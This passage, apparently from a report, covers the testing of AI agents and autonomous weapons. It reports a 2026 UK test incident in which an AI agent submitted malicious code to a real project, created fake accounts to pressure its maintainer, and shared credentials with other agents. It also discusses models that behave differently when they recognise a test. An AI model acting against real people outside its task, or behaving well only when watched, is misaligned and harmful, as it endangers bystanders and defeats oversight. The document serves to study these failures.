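Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.7 at 10,000 and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although no query in a test of 1,000 came near that rate.

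Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. The table compares their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Test queries | Deployment queries | Average error | Simpler method |
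|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | – | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so even a relative error that large could be small in absolute terms. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

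Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases.

In another experiment, closer to the behaviour of agents, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice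 questions may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This may not hold, because attackers adapt their queries to the model and users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts at up to 500,000 queries, while a popular model receives billions. They expect the forecasts to hold at that scale, but checking this before deployment would be too expensive.

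### Faults in an agent's tools

An agent can behave badly because something it depends on is broken. Yu and colleagues list faults in AI services, including data in the wrong format and changed or misused interfaces between programs. Such services often fail. ChatGPT, for example, had 173 outages in 2023. A tester can reproduce many of these faults by placing a small program between the agent and its tools to alter what the tools return.

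| Fault | What the agent receives | Possible silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool | An error or no reply | It reports the task as done |
| Missing data | An empty list and no error | It concludes that no records exist |
| Misleading result | Last year's price, labelled as today's | It places an order at the wrong price |
| Contradictory instructions | Two files with different account numbers | It picks one without asking |

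Fault injection partly solves the oracle problem here. The tester planted the contradiction, so they know that the agent should stop and ask, and they can judge that one response without a full specification of the agent's job.

Suppose a tester makes a search tool return an empty list in 200 runs. The agent finds the information another way in 90 runs, reports a problem in 70, and gives a confident wrong answer in 40. It therefore fails in 110 runs, and 36% of those failures are silent. But if the agent also gives wrong answers in 10 of 200 runs without the fault, only about 30 of the 40 are due to the fault. A success rate alone does not distinguish the 70 runs that a person can correct from the 40 that nobody will notice.

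The timing of a fault probably matters as much here as it did for the simulated cars. A wrong result stays in the text that the agent works from, so an error in the second step can affect all the later ones, while the same error just before the end may have no effect. Testers should inject the fault at different steps and record how long the agent takes to detect it.

Some faults are hard to think of in advance, such as an error in the description of the test itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes four incidents in cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. These were in effect unplanned fault injections. The company then looked for similar cases and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access.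 The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

### The UK institute's incident and its replay

A more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether agents could solve a hacking challenge by retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

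In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute found no resulting harm. In reasoning logged by the institute and quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent noted that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". It still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

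Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43 with Mythos 5, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. That range assumes the runs were independent, and they may not have been. iTnews reports that in one run, an agent publicly posted its account credentials for other agents taking the same test, and later left them instructions on how to coordinate. Runs that share the live internet can affect one another, and neither the usual error bars nor the 3/n rule accounts for this.

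The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters. The 21% figure does not measure how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use. But the missing filters explain only why nothing stopped the agent, not why it chose a target outside the task.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how UK AISI rebuilt the situation as a simulation and reran it with changes. In some versions, the researchers told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often.

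The first of these results works like a metamorphic test. A tester can know that the agent should attack less often when told that the victim is real, without specifying everything it should do in a hacking challenge. If the attack rate does not change, the agent has failed, unless it did not believe that the victim was real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) present evidence against that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They asked the model directly about the same situations and found that it often attacked even where it had answered that attacking would harm real people. Disbelief therefore cannot explain all the attacks, although a direct question may draw attention to a harm that the model would otherwise overlook.

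Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by concluding, for invalid reasons, that the targets were simulated. The conclusion happened to be true in the replay, but the model had reasoned the same way in July, when the targets were real people. This similarity is the best evidence that the replay reproduced the original failure. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

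### When the system recognises the test

A language model may detect clues that it is being tested, such as an invented company name or an oddly convenient password, and behave differently without anyone having intended it. Ordinary software behaves differently in a test only if somebody programs it to.

Let g be the share of tests that the model recognises. The failure rate that the tester measures is

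r_test = g × r_recognised + (1 − g) × r_unrecognised.

If the model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but fails in 1% of the rest, the tester will measure a failure rate of 0.1%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, the true rate in service could be ten times higher. More tests of the same kind would make the wrong figure more precise. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is normally 0.1%, but it is 1% if only 300 of those tests went unrecognised, and there is no bound if the model recognised them all.

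A test can also overstate how harmfully a model would behave, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may do things to them that it would not do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that developers treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence, rather than dismiss it, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, because the same reasoning led to an attack on a real person.

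Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In the replay, the newer Claude models attacked less, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A tester could compare the runs that mention a test with those that do not. If the attack rate is equally low in both, training is the likelier explanation. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the invalid justifications in the replay are a reason not to take its written reasoning at face value.

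In a separate evaluation, UK AISI found that two other Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, made no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research. It cautions that it tested only a limited number of scenarios and cannot rule out that the models' awareness of being evaluated affected the results.

Evaluators can measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use by mixing transcripts of both and asking the model to sort them. If it does no better than chance, the tests probably contain few obvious clues. A model that sorts them well may still not distinguish them when it isn't asked to.

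Estimates of rare behaviour might help with a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing inputs from a distribution broad enough to give at least a small probability to any input the model could receive in deployment, then estimating the probability of a catastrophic action. Extrapolation from activations would suit this purpose because it does not require constructing a situation that the model takes to be real. Catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident on meaningless input. So far, the estimates for single tokens from four-layer models are typically wrong by a factor of five or more, even after being adjusted using the true answers.

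## Testing autonomous weapon systems

In the UK institute's July test, agents acted against real people and organisations that had no part in their task. For a weapon, this is the most serious failure. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) calls it an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term also covers civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

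Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can still stop it. If an operator has to select each target or specific group of targets, the weapon is only semi-autonomous, although software may find the targets, rank them and time the shot. The definition covers hand-written code as well as neural networks.

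### One engagement from sensing to impact

Suppose a commander sends an attack drone to destroy tanks in an area five kilometres square, and gives it 30 minutes. The drone navigates by satellite and recognises vehicles with a camera and a neural network. Hand-written code determines whether the drone may attack.

| Step | Most useful methods | A wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Fault injection | Carrying on as if false or late data were good |
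| Classification | Metamorphic relations, importance sampling | Labelling a civilian vehicle as a tank |
| Target selection | Adaptive stress testing | Choosing a vehicle outside the area or beside a house |
| Release | Mutation testing, formal proof | Attacking after an order to abort |
| Final approach | Fault injection at different moments | Failing to turn away while it still can |

An enemy transmitter can imitate navigation satellites and shift the position that the drone calculates. If the drone is one kilometre outside its area and the false signal moves its calculated position two kilometres towards it, the software will calculate that the drone is inside. A tester can reproduce this by adding an error to the position data. The correct response is for the drone to detect that the satellite position disagrees with its motion sensors and hold its fire. A tester can inject late images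 just as easily, as with the delayed readings described earlier.

Testers can check a network's classifications on a test range because they parked the vehicles and know what each one is. But the mix of vehicles on the range affects what the results mean. Suppose the network recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 0.5% of civilian vehicles for tanks.

| | Tanks labelled "tank" | Civilian vehicles labelled "tank" | Share of these labels that are correct |
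|---|---|---|---|
| Test range: 100 tanks, 100 civilian vehicles | 95 | 0.5 | 99.5% |
| Target area: 2 tanks, 400 civilian vehicles | 1.9 | 2 | 49% |

The network performs equally well in both places, yet in the target area about half the vehicles it calls tanks are civilian.

To test target selection, the tester can define a failure as an attack outside the permitted area or within 50 metres of a house, and search a simulation for likely sequences of events that end in such an attack. For example, dust might hide a tank for three seconds, so that the tracking software locks on to the lorry behind it and the weapon attacks the lorry after it drives into a village.

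The code that releases the weapon is ordinary software, so classical methods work well on it. If a mutation tool deletes the check for an abort order and every test still passes, the tests do not cover that check. Engineers can also prove that the code never permits an attack when the position it receives is outside the authorised area, but the proof does not guarantee that the position is correct.

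At 40 metres per second, the drone covers the last 200 metres of its final approach in five seconds. If the video link takes one second in each direction and the operator needs two seconds to react, an order to abort based on something visible at the start of those five seconds arrives with one second left. The tester should send the order at many different moments to find the last one at which it works.

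Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. A drone that never attacks would pass every safety rule in this example but would not meet that requirement, so testers also have to count the tanks that the drone wrongly leaves alone.

### Where the test oracle runs out

The law of war forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island signalled their surrender to an unarmed US Navy drone, whose operators were watching through its camera. Actors on a test range can act out the obvious signs of surrender, such as raising their hands or waving a white flag, and a weapon that attacks them fails the test.

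In other cases, the image alone does not determine the correct label. A soldier lying still beside a rifle may be dead, wounded, hiding or taking aim, and the same image can show any of these. People at the scene use other information, such as what the soldier did a minute earlier or whether the unit has been trying to surrender.

The rule on proportionality is harder still. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Software can use the weapon's blast radius and the number of people nearby to estimate the expected harm, but the military advantage depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a tank may be very valuable while the tank blocks the only bridge and nearly worthless an hour later. There is no agreed formula for converting one into the other, and international judges have instead asked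 what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected.

The law provides a partial oracle. Almost any lawyer would condemn an attack on one lorry beside a full school bus, so testers can include such cases. But if six out of ten military lawyers consider an attack excessive, testers have no correct answer to compare with the weapon's decision.

A metamorphic relation can test for consistency without that answer. Let R(c, a) be 1 if the system permits an attack with c expected civilian casualties and military advantage a, and 0 if it doesn't. More casualties should never make an attack more acceptable:

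R(c₂, a) ≤ R(c₁, a) whenever c₂ > c₁.

A system breaks this rule if it approves an attack expected to kill ten civilians but refuses the same attack when it is expected to kill five. But a system that approves every attack satisfies the rule, because its answer never changes.

Many armed forces would therefore have a commander make these judgments before activating the weapon. The tester then has the more manageable job of checking that the weapon stays within the area, time and types of target the commander intended. The directive requires the weapon to stay within these limits, and to end the engagement or ask the operator for more input if it cannot complete the engagement within them.

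The commander's judgment can go out of date during a mission. Suppose civilians pass through the area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that some arrive within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is about 5% for a 30-minute mission and 45% for a six-hour one. A weapon that follows its instructions perfectly could still attack in circumstances that its commander would not have accepted.

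### Enemies, secrecy and constant updates

A weapon's failure rate in ordinary conditions does not predict how it will perform in combat, because an enemy looks for inputs that the system handles badly, as attackers did with the Go program KataGo.

Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test of a robot that detected approaching people. Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days improving the robot while US Marines walked around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The training data showed people walking, so the robot did not recognise people who moved or looked so different. The robot was not a weapon, but a weapon that recognises people in the same way would have the same weakness.

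The directive requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". In practice, this calls for a team of testers who try to defeat the system and try again after each repair. The result depends on the team's time and ingenuity, and a real enemy may have more of both.

Wartime data are scarce and often secret. An armed force may have thousands of images of its own tanks but few of the enemy's newest ones, and perhaps none of the decoys the enemy is holding in reserve. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking test results. Civilian researchers found many of the weaknesses described in earlier sections by testing public models, but they usually cannot test weapons.

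The software may also have to change within days, because enemies change their jamming and camouflage. The directive requires testers to confirm that AI algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If a programme can run ten live test attacks per version and all ten succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 26%. Developers can rerun thousands of simulations overnight, but the simulator may not include the new jamming that made the update necessary.

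### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Hand-written software can also cause unintended engagements. Patriot, a US air defence system with hand-written software, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies them from features such as speed and flight path, and its missiles can intercept aircraft and other missiles.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and believed the missile was coming towards them. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. A US F-16 later attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, injuring no one. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the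 system misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, named several contributing factors in the loss of the Tornado. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types in use worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. Friendly aircraft normally answer a battery's electronic query automatically with a code, but the Tornado did not, and the board thought that its equipment had probably failed.

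Tests of the code against its specification would probably have missed this. As far as the inquiry could establish, the software applied the criteria its designers had given it, but those criteria were wrong for that war. The shooting also required a flight path that fitted the criteria, no reply to the query, and a battery without its own communications, all at once.

In a January 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, noted that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews learned to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had expected. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

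About 60 Patriot batteries were monitoring this traffic, so the system had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, two shootings amount to a rate of one in a million. No live test programme could have been large enough to show a rate that low by the 3/n rule.

The panel also found that the electronic query system had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The panel recommended giving operators more control, which required changes to the software, displays and training.

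The panel also reported that Patriot destroyed eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and that none of them caused casualties.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines failure more broadly than engineers usually do, as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended. Possible causes include coding errors, malfunctions, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Under this definition, the loss of the Tornado was a failure even if the code met its specification. A bad test result likewise counts as a failure even if enemy deception or operator error caused it.

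The directive requires realistic testing of both hardware and software, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", but does not define this phrase or prescribe a method. Testers can search for such behaviour even though they cannot list it in advance. Suppose two drones each follow the rule "attack the nearest tank that no other drone has claimed". If jamming cuts the link between them, both may attack the same tank, and the second may arrive while medics are treating the crew. Testing one drone at a time would not reveal this problem, because each drone obeys its rule. A search that covers the behaviour of both drones and the timing of the jamming might reveal it.

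The directive requires developers to retest any changes made after the first round of operational testing, to make sure that critical safety features still work. The tests must identify new operating states, and a change to the "state transition matrix", a table of which states can follow which, may require retesting the whole system. This approach suits written code with modes such as "search", "track" and "attack". It suits neural networks less well, because retraining can change a network's decisions on any image without changing the modes or the table. Developers must still retest a retrained network, but the directive has no equivalent method for working out what has changed.

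The directive sets different requirements for AI than for the rest of the weapon. One senior official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements". For AI, the directive asks officials to develop testable requirements for the department's ethical principles, such as reliability and traceability. This difference reflects the lack of a full specification for a trained network.

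A weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before it enters service. Among other things, they have to confirm that:

- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force
- the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets
- tests have covered realistic conditions, including possible enemy action
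- someone will monitor the weapon in service for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The exemptions from senior review include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks by objects such as missiles. A new system with Patriot's role would probably qualify, even though Patriot has the best-known record of unintended engagements. The new system would still have to pass the required tests.

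The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. It defines autonomous weapons as ones that can engage targets without further human input, and then explains how to approve them. A commander can exercise "appropriate" judgment by choosing the time, place and type of target in advance. However, an official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses these capabilities.

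The public cannot check how strictly officials apply the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been published by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, but the 2023 text is the latest publicly available.

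The memorandum calls for both faster adoption of AI and rigorous testing. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this is a demanding standard for a neural network. The memorandum also sets a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing AI for national security, and calls for a dedicated AI test range if Congress funds it.

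Analysts disagree about how much of the directive needs to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating its definitions rather than replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. This would matter a great deal to testers. Under the current definitions, if one program identifies targets, another ranks them and a person approves each one in a few seconds, the weapon that strikes them is only semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review, even if the person almost never rejects a suggestion.

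### What the guidebook adds

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook advises test teams on how to meet the requirements of Directive 3000.09. According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from average performance and searching for failures between the planned test points.

The guidebook also recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods and involving testers early enough to influence how the military will use the system. Restricting how the system is used is a practical way to deal with a worst-case failure that engineers cannot fix. If a network sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks at dusk, commanders can restrict the weapon to daylight or to areas without farms. The restriction only helps if the unit using the weapon knows about it and follows it under pressure.

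The first edition leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. It therefore offers less guidance on testing weapons that learned to manoeuvre by trial and error than on testing those that only classify images, although the former are harder to test.

### British rules and legal reviews

British policy applies to a wider range of systems than the US directive. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sets requirements for AI throughout the armed forces, including systems that are not weapons, so the British rules are more likely to cover a program that ranks targets for human approval. They also spread checks over a project's whole life, while the US directive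 requires certain weapons to pass a review twice. But "context-appropriate" is no easier to turn into a test than the American "appropriate levels".

Britain must also review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its policy requires legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 extends them to modifications of autonomous weapons.

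A legal reviewer needs to know what a weapon will do, and for an autonomous weapon most of that information comes from testing. If testers report that a missile lands within five metres of its target 95% of the time, the reviewer can consider where commanders may use it. If they report that a network classified 95% of test images correctly, the reviewer also needs to know what the other 5% showed. Misclassifying ambulances, unlike misclassifying rocks, could make the weapon unlawful to use near a hospital.

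Article 36 lets each state choose its own method of review. It sets no common standard for testing, and no outside body checks the result. Governments rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot compare how much evidence British and American lawyers demand.

### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, is the Pentagon's independent authority on whether weapons work. Under Directive 3000.09, it develops standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, and it approves the test plans and judges the results for the largest programmes and others on its oversight list.

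In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Of the 126 posts, 106 had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also ended contractor support within seven days. By September 2025 the number of posts had risen to 45, Defense News reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

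Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and argued that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. In a speech that November, he said his wider reforms aimed "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The idea is that a soldier with an imperfect new weapon may be safer than one still waiting for it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in June 2026 that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the test office's oversight. GAO (2026) reported that ending one support contract interrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff told the auditors that they had to take on more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that gaps had appeared in electronic warfare. Those gaps are particularly bad for autonomous weapons, because jamming and false signals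 are among the inputs an enemy is most likely to choose. The reorganisation also closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies.

Defense News reports that the office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Breaking Defense reports that the list had 173 programmes before the office removed 90. The Defense News account is more plausible, because the list held 237 to 266 programmes in each of the four years up to 2024. The office removed some programmes for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation.

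Another gap is in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast procurement route where the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active projects in February 2026. Directive 3000.09 requires testing on every route, but without independent oversight, the service that wants the weapon largely judges its own tests.

The auditors found an increased risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented weaknesses. They did not identify a weapon that had done so, but this is weak reassurance because a smaller test office is also less likely to find one.

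In August 2026, a group of lawmakers told Hegseth in a letter that he had given no analysis to justify the decision (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

Slow testing is a problem. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that Pentagon policies did not fully reflect the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early and test each version of a product as they develop it. Programmes that test late find problems late, which has contributed to delays. GAO made 13 recommendations, all still open in March 2026. Earlier testing could therefore speed up some programmes, but it requires enough testers to take part from the start.

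### Ten AI projects under review

A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, some still at an early stage, whose purposes included identifying targets and processing surveillance data. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports the officials' main answers.

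| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

The first answer may be a good sign, because a team that looks for risks should find some. The third is more worrying, because monitoring in service is often the only way to discover failures the tests missed. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 makes such monitoring a condition of approval. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and not all were weapons projects.

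The division responsible for promoting the principles was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations on staffing and coordination but had not carried them out by 22 October.

### The Senate's testing rules

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require that operators can supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also require the test office to make sure that the weapons work against adaptive enemies. In its budget request that year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

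The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be very useful for estimating how often rare failures happen. If a weapon nearly attacks a friendly vehicle 50 times for each time it attacks one, near misses would expose the problem long before anyone was killed. The records of target choices would show investigators what the weapon had detected in each case.

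On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released its negotiated text for the final bill. The House published its own version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled all their differences. The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes standards for networked autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. The committee's testing provisions from June were still not law on 8 December.

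The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. It wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Can testing justify using such a weapon?

Directive 3000.09 assumes that testing can show whether an autonomous weapon is reliable enough to use. On this view, every weapon sometimes fails, and commanders already use artillery and missiles whose errors they know only as averages. They may therefore use an autonomous weapon under the conditions in which realistic tests show that it makes acceptably few mistakes. The argument is strongest for a weapon that attacks distinctive military objects, such as incoming missiles, in places with few civilians, because testers usually know the correct decision in each test and can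 repeat the test many times.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A commander has to judge in advance whether an attack will distinguish between soldiers and civilians and whether the expected harm is excessive. Commanders can't do this without knowing what the weapon will attack. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. For all others, it proposes human supervision and limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and situations of use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a growing number of states and organisations are calling for regulation or a ban.

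A weapon's average failure rate does not show how predictable its failures are. Suppose that 1% of artillery shells land off target, scattered at random, and that a drone's network also makes a mistake in 1% of attacks. The gunner can allow for the scatter by aiming a safe distance from houses. The network's mistakes, however, may all involve one kind of vehicle, such as a school bus with a ladder on its roof. If nobody has discovered this, keeping a distance will not prevent the mistakes, and a thousand drones with the same network will all make the same one, which is much less likely with a thousand soldiers.

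More testing could in principle uncover the problem with the bus, so this objection weakens as test methods improve. Better tests do less to answer the objection based on surrender and excessive harm, because they cannot settle cases where people disagree about the right answer. That objection applies mainly to weapons that would have to make these judgments themselves, which a weapon that attacks only radar transmitters in an empty desert seldom has to do.

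Delay and human error also kill people. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending to attack. Patriot crews, by contrast, trusted a wrong classification from the software. Neither case shows whether people or software are safer in general, but together they show that a fair test has to compare the weapon with the people it would replace, in the same situations and with the same time to decide.

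In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the effects of "imperfect alignment". His argument is most persuasive for defensive weapons in an ongoing war, where commanders can estimate the harm from each month of delay. It is less persuasive as a general rule, because nobody knows how much harm an untested weapon will do until somebody tests it, and much of that harm may fall on civilians who had no say in the decision. Not every supplier accepts the argument. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it.

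The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels" of risk, and the ICRC calls for effects that people can "sufficiently" predict, but neither sets a numerical threshold. A tester who has shown that a weapon attacks the wrong target in no more than one of 1,000 engagements therefore cannot tell from either document whether that rate is low enough.
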